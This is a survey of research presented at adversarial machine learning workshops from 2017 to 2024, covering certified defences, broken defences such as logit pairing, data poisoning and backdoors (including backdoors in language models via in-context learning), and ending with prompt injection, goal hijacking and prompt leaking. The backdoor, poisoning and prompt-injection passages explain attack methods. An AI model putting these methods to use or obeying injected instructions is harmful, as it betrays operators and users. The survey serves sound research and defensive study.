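Solving a separate program for every image and rival class would still take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use a companion problem, the dual, where any valid solution gives a lower bound on the true smallest gap. They get a good solution from a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. Ordinary training uses a similar pass, so they can train the network to make this guarantee as strong as possible.

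They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowing attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The trained network got 1.80% of unaltered digits wrong, and was guaranteed to get at most 5.82% wrong under any attack within that limit. A strong standard attack produced an error of 4.11%, so the true worst case lay between 4.11% and 5.82%. An ordinarily trained network got only 1.07% of unaltered digits wrong, but the same attack raised its error to 81.68%. The only comparable guarantee at the time was an error of at most 35%.

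The loss of accuracy was greater on harder data. On a set of clothing pictures, the guaranteed network got 21.73% of unaltered images wrong, against 9.36% for the ordinary one. Training on the digits took about five hours on one graphics processor and between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as normal training. Wong and Kolter called training on photographs of ImageNet size "completely infeasible".

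### Interval bound propagation

At the 2018 workshop, Sven Gowal gave a talk on a much cruder method that worked better in most tests. The method, described in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer.

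An interval is easiest to store as a centre μ and a radius r. When a layer computes Wx + b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The signs don't affect the radius because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does the most damage.

Suppose a single unit computes y = 2x₁ − x₂ at the point x = (0.5, 0.2), and each input can move by up to 0.1. The output interval has centre 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If a positive result means "cat", this proves that the answer is "cat" for every permitted input. A ReLU after this unit would leave the interval unchanged, since both ends are positive.

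With more than one unit, the intervals can become wider than necessary. Suppose a second unit passes on x₁, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network's final score is the first unit minus the second. Interval arithmetic subtracts the second unit's highest value from the first unit's lowest to get a minimum of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the second's lowest from the first's highest to get a maximum of 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. It therefore can't rule out a negative score. But the final score equals x₁ − x₂, which is never below 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The calculated minimum is too low because it requires x₁ to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second, which can't happen.

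In a deep network such errors accumulate, and earlier researchers had concluded that they needed tighter bounds, which take more computation. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained on the loose bound learns weights that make the bound fairly tight. They start training with ε at zero and raise it slowly, while gradually increasing the emphasis on the worst-case scores. For one of their digit networks at ε = 0.3, the intervals alone guaranteed an error of at most 8.21%, and an exact solver could lower this only to 8.05%.

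The next table gives verified error, the share of test images with no proof of a correct answer. The figures come from the paper's 2019 revision and may differ from those Gowal presented in Montreal. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Limit, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Previous best | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
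| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

The method succeeded partly because it was fast. Training a small network took 3.5 seconds for each pass through the digits, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. The speed left time to try larger networks and better settings. The older method still did better on CIFAR-10 at the smallest limit tested, 2/255.

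These results were far from a usable guarantee for photographs. At 8/255, a change most people would struggle to see, about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images had no certificate. Gowal and colleagues also trained what they believed was the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, using shrunken images and a limit of one brightness step in 255. Its verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing, and it misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images.

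### How two papers undid logit pairing

Most defences had no proof that they worked. Their inventors attacked them with the best available method and reported how many of the model's answers stayed the same. Gowal and colleagues use a picture of an eight to show how this can mislead. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the model's gradients in small steps, failed to change the model's answer after 200 steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the model read the eight as a two.

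Logit pairing, which Google researchers proposed in March 2018, became the best-known case of this problem at the workshops. Logits are the raw scores a classifier gives each class. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained a network to give similar logits to an image and an altered version of it. They reported that the network classified 27.9% of ImageNet images correctly under attack, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training, the leading alternative. The attacker could see the whole model and change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

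Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, first tested this defense with its developers' own code. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 made accuracy fall sharply. Under the researchers' own version of the same attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, the model classified only 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the class the attacker had chosen. The developers accepted the result for the model they had released, but said their published figures came from other models that they had not released.

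In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested the whole family of defences on three image datasets. The family includes two variants that need less computation. Clean logit pairing pulls together the scores of different unaltered images, and logit squeezing keeps all the scores small. In the table below, "before" is accuracy under PGD with its usual settings, and "after" is accuracy under a stronger version. The first row gives the defenders' claim and the result of Engstrom and colleagues.

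| Defence | Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, released model | Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training only | Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, no adversarial training | MNIST | 96.0% | 88.9% |
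| Adversarial training only | MNIST | 95.2% | 88.0% |

Mosbach and colleagues strengthened an existing attack. On the digits, they took larger steps, 200 of them instead of 40, and repeated the attack from 10,000 random starting points. The larger and more numerous steps alone cut the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%, and the repeated starts lowered it further.

Both teams plotted the model's error around individual images to find out why this worked. An attack changes an image in the direction that increases the error, and on an ordinary model this usually leads to an adversarial example. Logit pairing could make the error surface bumpy, so that an attack got stuck on a small hill near the original image. For some digits, only a few starting points in thousands led to an adversarial example, but the model was still vulnerable because an attacker needs only one.

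The stronger attack also changed which defence looked best. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the released logit-pairing model scored about six points higher than plain adversarial training under the usual attack, but almost 13 points lower under the stronger one.

Adversarial logit pairing, however, held up well on the MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.3% for adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues thought this might be real robustness, though they couldn't rule out that a bumpy loss surface was still preventing the attacks from finding adversarial examples.

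The lesson for adaptive attacks was that an attacker who knows the defence may need only better settings and more attempts. Switching to a different attack was not enough by itself. Mosbach and colleagues also tried one that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and logit squeezing still appeared to have 54.1% accuracy on the digits. They recommended searching systematically over step sizes and step counts, and restarting the attack many times. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, cites their paper.

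The 2018 workshop accepted both critiques, although Alexey Kurakin, one of the defence's inventors, was on its programme committee. It is unclear whether he reviewed them. The exchange seems to have been friendly, since Engstrom and colleagues thanked all three inventors for releasing their code, which made the test much easier.

### The "toy" problem

By 2020, researchers had proofs of robustness to small changes in small images, but for everything else they relied on tests that often overstated robustness. The organisers of that year's ICLR workshop asked whether researchers were working on the right problem. In their call for papers, they described robustness within an Lp ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of the original, as a "toy" problem, meaning that it was artificial. They wrote that it had proved very hard and was "mostly unsolved", and that solving it would still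 leave a model far from fully robust.

They suggested that real systems might even be easier to protect. A malware detector, an ad blocker or a voice assistant works in one setting, where an attacker faces particular obstacles that a defence could exploit. A defence against every small change to every picture has no such obstacles to rely on.

The call set out five directions. The table shows how many of the 16 accepted papers followed each one, based on a count made for this report from the papers' titles and, for four papers, parts of the text.

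| Direction | Clear fit | Possible fit |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness beyond Lp balls | 3 | 0 |
| Defences that use memory or context, or fail gracefully | 0 | 0 |
| Learning methods designed for privacy | 0 | 1 |
| Fairness when a model's owner will not cooperate | 0 | 2 |
| Friendly uses of adversarial methods | 1 | 0 |

Four papers clearly followed the call, and three more did on a generous reading. Two of those three were about fairness and one was about sharing genetic data. The genetic data paper may have added privacy to existing methods, which was the approach the organisers hoped to replace. Of the other nine papers, eight were about robustness in the usual sense and one was about backdoors.

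*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* fits clearly under friendly uses. It urged researchers to talk to protesters and others who attack systems for the public good. The three papers under the first heading each went beyond Lp-bounded perturbations in a different way.

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) measures changes by how far brightness has to travel. In a row of three pixels with values 0, 200 and 0, moving the bright spot one place to the right gives 0, 0 and 200. This change is enormous in the L-infinity norm because two pixels have changed by 200, but the brightness has moved only one place. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019), which introduced attacks based on this measure, points out that a change can also be small in the L-infinity norm but move brightness a long way, such as taking a little brightness from every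 pixel on the left of a large picture and adding it on the right.

In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), Maximilian Wolff altered text instead of images. He replaced ordinary letters in machine-written text with near-identical ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic letter for the English "e". A reader would hardly notice the change, but a computer treats the letters as different characters. When he replaced every "e" and "a", a detector based on the language model RoBERTa recognised only 0.26% of the machine-written text. The attack also worked on other detectors. It needed no gradients, and a limit on pixel values has no obvious equivalent for text.

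The third paper was about images degraded by things such as fog, blur or a noisy sensor, rather than by an attacker. Networks lose accuracy faster than people do as images get worse. The paper's later version, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), describes training on batches that are half clean images and half images with random noise added. This work departed from the Lp ball, and also from security, since it has no adversary in the usual sense.

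The invited talks matched the call more closely than the papers did. Zico Kolter, who had shared the award for certified defences in 2017, spoke on moving beyond "provable" robustness. Wong and Kolter had already ended their 2017 paper by asking for work on attacks that norms don't describe, such as rotated images or the printed glasses that had fooled a face recognition system.

Greg Yang and Hadi Salman co-wrote both the Wasserstein paper and two papers on certified defences that appeared at the same workshop, so the people who accepted the criticism and the people who ignored it were not clearly separate groups.

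### Benchmarks, detection and failed attacks in 2021

Judging by the next year's workshops, many researchers preferred to improve the tests for the toy problem before moving on from it. In May 2021 *RobustBench*, a benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, received an honourable mention at ICLR's workshop. Two of the team, Maksym Andriushchenko and Matthias Hein, had also helped to show the weaknesses of logit pairing.

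RobustBench ranks published models by how many of their answers stay correct under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. These attacks adjust their step sizes automatically, which removes the main weakness of the logit-pairing tests, where the defenders chose the settings. One of the rankings uses CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The benchmark's standard rules exclude some designs that automatic attacks handle badly, such as models with randomized answers. RobustBench also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model, so a model's rank may later fall.

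The logit-pairing case is a good argument for benchmarks of this kind. Because Kannan and colleagues had specified a dataset, a perturbation limit and an attacker, others could show within months that the claim did not hold for the released model. A claim of robustness "in the real world" is much harder to refute. Certified defences also need this precision, because a proof must state exactly which changes it covers.

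Another argument is that small changes are a minimum test. An attacker who can alter an image freely can alter it by 8/255, so a model that fails at that size is not secure against that attacker. The argument holds if the attacker controls the image file. It is weaker if the attacker must work through a camera, which can wipe out subtle changes, and it doesn't apply to malware.

The Wasserstein work offers some evidence that attacks developed for Lp balls carry over to other limits more easily than certified defences do. The 2019 paper adapted PGD fairly directly, by changing the step that brings an altered image back within the limit. It also found that existing certified defences could not easily be extended, and that proofs for the new limit would need fundamentally new techniques. Lp balls were therefore a reasonable setting for developing attacks and testing habits, but a poor basis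 for guarantees against other threats.

Two contributions linked to ICML's workshop that July were about spotting unreliable claims. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Maura Pintor and seven colleagues, including Carlini and Biggio, lists measurable signs that an attack failed because of its own flaws. For example, an attack may find a successful adversarial example but return a later image that fails, or it may receive gradients of zero and never move from its starting point. The list draws on the experience of people who break defences, and a defence's inventors can use it to check their own tests. If a test shows one of these signs, they should fix the attack before reporting any robustness.

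Researchers had proposed many detectors, which reject suspicious images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Florian Tramèr argued that, leaving computing time aside, detecting such images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

Tramèr showed how to turn a system that can refuse to label an image into a classifier that never refuses. If the old system labels an unaltered image correctly, and either gives the right label or refuses for every altered version within a distance ε, then the new classifier is right for every version within ε/2. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of its input for one the old system accepts, and returns that image's label.

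With a single pixel of brightness 100 and ε = 8, the attacker of the new classifier may move the pixel by up to 4, say to 104. The classifier then tries every value from 100 to 108. These include the original value, 100, so the old system will accept at least one. They are also all within 8 of the original, where the old system either rejects the input or labels it correctly, so any label the classifier finds must be correct.

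For a picture of three pixels, this means trying up to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 images. For a colour photograph, the number is far beyond any computer, so nobody could use the classifier, but it is useful for judging claims. If a team reports a detector that withstands changes of 8/255, this implies that a classifier exists with the same accuracy at 4/255. If that accuracy is far above anything researchers have achieved with real classifiers, the team has either made a breakthrough or tested the detector with too weak an attack. The argument doesn't show which, because a detector might conceivably do something that no fast classifier can, but a weak attack was more likely given the record of broken defences.

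## How did the workshops treat backdoors and poisoned data?

Few papers at the general workshops were about attacks on training. At the workshops at NeurIPS 2018, ICML 2019 and 2022, and ICLR 2020, 6 of 129 papers had titles about poisoning or backdoors. This count excludes the 2018 encore papers and work on related problems, such as faulty participants in shared training. The first workshop, in 2017, gave one of its two paper awards to work on backdoors, and in 2023 the subject had two workshops of its own. The 2017 paper assumed that the attacker controlled all of training. By 2022, a few hundred slightly altered pictures could be enough for an attack.

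### Backdoors in the supply chain

*BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), won the 2017 award for best attack paper. Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. Two days before that year's NIPS deadline, one type of Amazon machine had reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible price. Gu and colleagues asked what a dishonest supplier of trained networks could do to its customers.

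In the first scenario, the customer sends the supplier a training set and the exact design of a network, and gets back the trained weights. The customer then tests the network on private data and accepts it only if it is accurate enough. The supplier can train the network in any way but can't change its design. This rules out the simplest backdoor, a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, so the same weights have to handle normal inputs correctly and also respond to the trigger.

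The supplier can easily plant the backdoor by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to each copy, giving the copies the wrong label and training the model on the originals and copies together. With 60,000 handwritten digits, for example, the supplier might copy 6,000, brighten one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and relabel every copied 7 as a 1. That corner is always dark in ordinary images, so nobody sets off the backdoor by accident.

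Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little for the customer's test to catch, and the network gave the attacker's answer for at least 99.91% of digits with the trigger.

They then attacked a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note.

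| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

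In the second scenario, a customer downloads the American network and retrains only its last few layers on Swedish signs, keeping the early layers, which pick out shapes. When the signs carried the trigger, a clean network adapted in this way got 70.2% of them right, and the backdoored one got 61.6%. The larger drop of 25% given in the abstract required another step, in which the attacker found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger. On ordinary signs it fell to 68.3%, against 72.7% for the clean network, a difference that a customer with no clean network for comparison might well not notice.

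Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solved adversarial examples. An adversarial example exploits a mistake in a model whose training nobody tampered with, but a network that responds to a yellow square in a special way is doing the kind of thing networks are built to do. This seems right, at least for visible triggers, because a proof that tiny changes to an input can't alter the answer doesn't apply to a change as large as a sticker.

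The final version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, came out in 2019 in *IEEE Access*, a broad engineering journal, with a fourth author and a new subtitle. The workshop's best attack paper therefore appeared in neither a machine learning main track nor one of the four leading security venues.

### Poisoned data that looks ordinary

An obvious defence against poisoned data is to remove suspicious examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested this defence in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), which they presented as a poster at ICML's 2019 workshop. Their attacker doesn't use a trigger and wants the trained model to make more mistakes. The attacker can only add examples, up to 3% of the original number.

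They tested five filters, each of which scores how unusual an example looks and discards those with the highest scores. One measures the distance from an example to its fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker can defeat it by putting six poisoned examples in the same place. Each then has five neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score, however far the group is from the other examples.

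Another filter measures each example's distance from the average of its class. A few poisoned examples hardly move that average, so clustering them doesn't help the attacker, who instead looks for the most damaging position within the filter's cut-off. A direct search would be very slow because the attacker would have to work out how the model changes for each candidate position. One of the paper's shortcuts is to first pick "decoy" weights, which do badly on the test data but fit the training data well, and then look for examples that would make training arrive at those weights.

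With 3% poisoned data, the attacks got past the data filters and raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks that the team tried got past the filters. Data filtering, much like the broken image defences, had looked stronger than it was because attackers hadn't planned for it.

The attacker in the test knew the original training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Koh and colleagues argue that a good defence should withstand even an attacker who knows this much. However, they concentrated on simple linear classifiers and on datasets too big to check by hand. A person reading the poisoned emails might still have found them odd.

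The comparable paper for deep networks and images is *Sleeper Agent*, by Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), a poster at AdvML-Frontiers in 2022. The poisoned images in *BadNets* were easy to spot because each had a visible trigger and the wrong label. In *Sleeper Agent*, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, no pixel changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the trigger never appears in the training data. An earlier attack had also hidden the trigger, but it failed on networks trained from scratch.

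Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify dogs with a small coloured patch as cats. The attacker slightly alters some pictures of cats, which keep their cat labels and don't contain the patch. This can work because training on a picture shifts the network's weights in some direction, and different pictures can shift them in the same direction. The attacker works out which shift would make the network classify patched dogs as cats, then adjusts the cat pictures until training on them produces nearly the same shift.

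Souri and colleagues measure the mismatch as 1 − (g · h)/(‖g‖‖h‖), where g is the push from the altered pictures and h is the push the attacker wants. The mismatch is zero when g and h point in exactly the same direction. For a network with two weights, if g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so the mismatch is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

The attacker can't see the victim's network, so they do all of this on a stand-in network. Two refinements together raised the success rate by more than 250%. The attacker altered the pictures that most affect training, and retrained the stand-in several times on the unfinished poison so that it behaved more like a network trained on poisoned data.

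The results below are for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Altered pictures | Share of training set | Patched images read as the attacker's class | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.7% | 92.3% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.5% | 92.3% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.3% | 92.2% |

In these tests, the stand-in network had the same design as the victim's, which helps the attacker. The paper reports that the attack also works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's design, and on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Someone who posts pictures online for others to collect could therefore plant a backdoor without any contact with the victim.

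### Poisoned updates

In **federated learning**, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from filtering the data. Arjun Nitin Bhagoji gave a talk on this weakness at the 2018 workshop. The full paper is *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, by Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018).

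In one attack on federated learning, the attacker controls a single participant and wants the shared model to misclassify one chosen image, for example to call a particular sandal a sneaker. Mislabelling that participant's own data didn't work because the other participants' updates outweighed its effect, so the attacker changes the update itself. If ten participants count equally, the server divides each update by ten. An attacker who wants to raise a weight by 0.2 can therefore send a change of 2, which averaging reduces to 0.2.

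In a test with ten participants and a set of clothing pictures, the shared model became highly confident in the wrong answer after about three rounds but still classified other clothing well. The attack also worked against two averaging rules designed to tolerate faulty participants.

However, the server could detect this simple boosting attack in every round by checking whether an update on its own made the model less accurate or looked statistically unlike the others. Bhagoji and colleagues then had the attacker alternate between causing the error and making the update look normal, and this version escaped detection in almost every round.

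The method for making a model misread one image remained in use, although this is a smaller achievement than planting a trigger that works on any image. *Partner in Crime* (2024) uses both the simple and the stealthy version as baselines. At AdvML-Frontiers in 2022, the *Sleeper Agent* team and two colleagues presented another poster, on planting backdoors through federated learning by anticipating other participants' actions.

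### Workshops on data and backdoors

The first dedicated meeting, NeurIPS's Workshop on Dataset Curation and Security, took place online in December 2020. Its organisers argued that many of a model's faults come from its dataset, and that the datasets used to train deep networks had become too large for experts to curate by hand.

Dataset security was one of four areas listed on a copy of the NeurIPS workshop's website, alongside policy and privacy, bias, and the scraping and labelling of data. The call for papers listed poisoning and backdoors first. The invited talks included Madry's *What Do Our Models Learn?* (2020), Nowak's *Dataset Curation via Active Learning* (2020), Choi's *Adversarial, Socially Aware, and Commonsensical Data* and O'Sullivan's *Don't Steal Data* (2020). Judging by these titles, the speakers were more interested in making good datasets, or obtaining data fairly, than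 in deliberate sabotage.

According to Purdue University's *BANDS Workshop at ICLR 2023* (2023), Xiangyu Zhang organised ICLR's backdoor workshop with his colleagues Guanhong Tao and Kaiyuan Zhang, both doctoral students, and researchers elsewhere. Their call covered new attacks on vision, language and physical systems. It also covered detecting a backdoored model, possibly with no clean data or no access to its weights, removing the backdoor, and proving that a model is safe from one. The organisers also asked which defences would be practical. *Keynote Talk by Amir Houmansadr* (2023) shows that at least one speaker came from computer security.

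None of the eight related meetings listed on the ICLR workshop's website has "backdoor" or "poisoning" in its title. The list leaves out the 2020 dataset workshop, which was probably the closest in subject.

Backdoors in Deep Learning followed at NeurIPS on 15 December 2023 (Harikumar 2023, *Deadline Extended*). Khoa Doan organised it with Eugene Bagdasaryan, Goldblum, Goldstein, Haripriya Harikumar, Yingjie Lao, Ang Li, Aniruddha Saha, Anh Tran and Kok-Seng Wong. Saha had led the work on the hidden-trigger attack that *Sleeper Agent* set out to improve, and Goldblum and Goldstein had helped write *Sleeper Agent*.

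In *Co-organized NeurIPS Workshop*, the organisers blame backdoors on insecure pretraining and outsourcing, as *BadNets* had six years earlier. The interest in good uses of backdoors was new. In his announcement, Doan called a backdoor "a foe and a friend at the front door". The NeurIPS programme includes talks by Jonas Geiping and Ruoxi Jia, a paper co-written by Siddharth Garg of the *BadNets* team, and another by a group that included Tao and Kaiyuan Zhang from BANDS.

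The same conference had a contest to find backdoors, which its organisers called trojans. Mazeika (2023) promised in *TDC 2023 Update* to announce the winners at a separate three-hour event the next day.

The general workshops continued to cover the subject alongside these meetings. At AdvML-Frontiers in July 2023, five of about 80 posters had poisoning or backdoors in their titles. One argued that defences against poisoning conflict with methods for making a model work equally well for different groups.

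### Backdoors and poison as protection

A company that spends heavily on training a network may want to prove that a copy is stolen. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, by Yossi Adi and colleagues, an encore paper at the 2018 workshop, proposed using a backdoor as proof. The owner trains the network to give particular odd answers to a secret set of images. A network trained independently would be very unlikely to give the same answers, so a suspect network that does is probably a copy.

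However, a thief can use any method for removing backdoors to remove this kind of watermark. At ICML's workshop the next year, Xinyun Chen and colleagues, including Bo Li and Dawn Song, had a poster on doing so with unlabelled data. If researchers found an easy way to remove backdoors from any downloaded network, these watermarks would be worthless.

Poisoned data can also protect people. Companies have built facial recognition systems from photographs they collected online. Several researchers proposed altering photographs slightly before posting them, so that a system trained on them would later fail to recognise the person. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a test with changes of at most 8/255, in which a recognition model identified protected people correctly 8% of the time, about half the rate under an earlier method.

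Evani Radiya-Dixit gave a short talk at ICML's 2021 workshop and had a paper there with Florian Tramèr. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), which the pair wrote with two colleagues, explains why altering photographs to evade facial recognition fails over time. A person alters a photograph once, before posting it, and can't improve the alteration after a company has collected the photograph. The company can keep the photograph and try again with every new model. It could design a model to defeat the alteration, or wait for computer vision to improve.

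Researchers tested two tools, LowKey and Fawkes, which has been downloaded more than 500,000 times, and showed that later technology could undo the protection of pictures collected earlier. There can't be an arms race in which each side answers the other's last move, because a better version of Fawkes would protect only new photographs, and a company that had collected the old ones would still have them.

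This reverses the usual advantage in adversarial machine learning, where a defender publishes a model and the attacker can take time to study it. It also explains why poisoning can be a serious threat but poor protection. An attacker planting a backdoor needs to succeed only once against one victim, while someone using poisoning to hide from facial recognition has to defeat every company for as long as the photographs exist. The argument is weaker for people who need protection only for a short time, but they would have to know that in advance.

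### Backdoors in language models

A sign classifier does only one job, so an attacker knows what to sabotage. A language model will attempt almost any task, and users can teach it one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called **in-context learning**. To sort film reviews, for instance, a user writes out some reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", then adds a new one for the model to label. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, a poster at AdvML-Frontiers, asked whether a backdoor could still work when users choose the task in this way.

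In this threat model, the attacker must meet three conditions. When the trigger is present, the model must give the attacker's answer on the chosen task, however the user words the prompt. Without the trigger, it must do that task as well as before. It must also do all other tasks as well as before, because a user who finds it bad at translation, for example, may stop using it. In the example given, the trigger is the word "Instance", which makes the model call any review negative.

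The attack trains a public model further on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. The penalty is meant to protect the model's other abilities, but it worked only partly. Most of the backdoored models kept at least 75% of their performance on other tasks, and a loss close to 25% would probably be noticeable.

The team trained the backdoor with one style of prompt and tested it with 12 others. In the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the 12. It was less reliable in the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Choosing the prompts that gave the most accurate answers did not protect users, because those prompts also tended to make the backdoor work best.

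Only users with access to the model's weights could remove the backdoor. They could do so by training the model on ordinary text for 500 steps, compared with 400,000 in its original training, however long the attacker had spent inserting the backdoor. The backdoor in *BadNets* had survived retraining because the customer left most of the network unchanged, including the neurons that detected the trigger.

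Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model doesn't have this option. Kandpal and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened if the worked examples in the prompt contained the trigger alongside correct labels, though less so in larger models. A user would have to know the trigger to do this, and the researchers found no prompt-only defence that worked without that knowledge. Their largest model was small even by 2023 standards, so the trend with size is more worrying than any single figure.

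Later work removed the need to tamper with the model. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that retraining a large model is expensive for an attacker too, and instead puts the triggers in the worked examples in the prompt. The attacker then needs to control part of the prompt, which for many applications is much easier than controlling training.

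## How far did the themes move to attacks on language models?

Almost none of the papers at AdvML-Frontiers were about language models in 2022, but about one in ten were in 2023 and at least one in six in 2024. The change was more abrupt across the three conferences as a whole, because new teams started workshops devoted to language models and later to agents. Work on altered images and certified defences continued.

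### Three editions of one series

AdvML-Frontiers is the best workshop for measuring the change because it kept its name and most of its organisers for three years. The counts below were made for this report, mainly from paper titles. The strict count includes papers whose titles name language models, a specific model such as GPT, or jailbreaks. The broad count adds other work on text and on foundation models, which are large models trained for general use and then adapted to many tasks. Both counts include work on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and reply in text.

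The 2023 list contains 88 papers once duplicates are removed. ICML lists every paper twice, first as one of 9 talks or 79 posters and again in a second list that labels everything a talk. A few papers have different titles in the two lists. For instance, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* evidently reappears as *Introducing Vision into Large Language Models Expands Attack Surfaces and Failure Implications*.

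| Edition | Papers | Language models, strict | Language models, broad | Changes to images | Certified defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 0 | 1 (2%) | 24 (45%) | 4 (8%) |
| 2023 | 88 | 6 (7%) | 10 (11%) | 31 (35%) | 8 (9%) |
| 2024 | 31 listed | At least 5 (16%) | At least 8 (26%) | – | – |

The image column follows the rule used above for the 2018 to 2020 workshops and includes most of the certified defences. Another reader's count might differ from either figure by four or five papers.

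Nobody at the 2022 ICML workshop presented a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The closest paper on its list was *Self-Destructing Models*, by Eric Mitchell, Peter Henderson and colleagues, who wanted to train foundation models that are hard to adapt to harmful uses. In a small experiment, they trained a language model to remain good at predicting a person's occupation from a biography but become a poor starting point for predicting gender.

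The six papers in the strict count for 2023 all concerned language models but otherwise had little in common. One was the study of backdoors and in-context learning described earlier. Others dealt with private information memorised by models, recognising models with watermarked output, and the geometry behind word sequences that disrupt a model on almost any input. Only two were clearly about getting a model to produce output its developers had tried to prevent. The broad count adds a paper on adversarial prompts for foundation models, one on machine translation and two on the robustness of ordinary language-processing systems.

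The figures for 2024 are minimums because NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)* lists authors but no titles for 31 papers. Five could be matched to titles that meet the strict rule. Three more have the same author lists as known papers on language models, which cover testing for backdoors, watermarks and copyrighted text, and why prompts can get a model to break its rules. The broad count includes these three, though an identical author list is weaker evidence than a title.

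The total of 31 may also be too low. The ICML page for 2022 lists authors for only 37 of that year's 53 papers. If the 2024 page is missing the same proportion, there were about 44 papers, and the eight known to be about language models make up 18%. The share would be higher if any of the missing papers were also about language models. It almost certainly rose from 2023, but these figures don't establish that it doubled.

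### "Ignore Previous Prompt"

*Ignore Previous Prompt*, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, did the most to introduce prompt injection to the adversarial robustness workshops, but they presented it at a separate NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety in December 2022. It won a best paper award there.

At the time, many companies built a product by writing a short instruction and adding whatever the customer typed. A grammar checker might consist of the instruction "Correct this to standard English" followed by the customer's sentence. The model receives both as one piece of text, with nothing to mark which words came from the company. A customer can therefore type a new instruction instead of a sentence, and the model may follow it. Software engineers have dealt with similar faults in databases for decades, where a program runs text typed by a visitor as a command.

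Perez and Ribeiro defined two goals for an attacker. In **goal hijacking**, the attacker makes the model abandon the operator's task and print a phrase the attacker chose. In **prompt leaking**, the attacker makes the model reveal the operator's instructions, which a company may regard as a trade secret.

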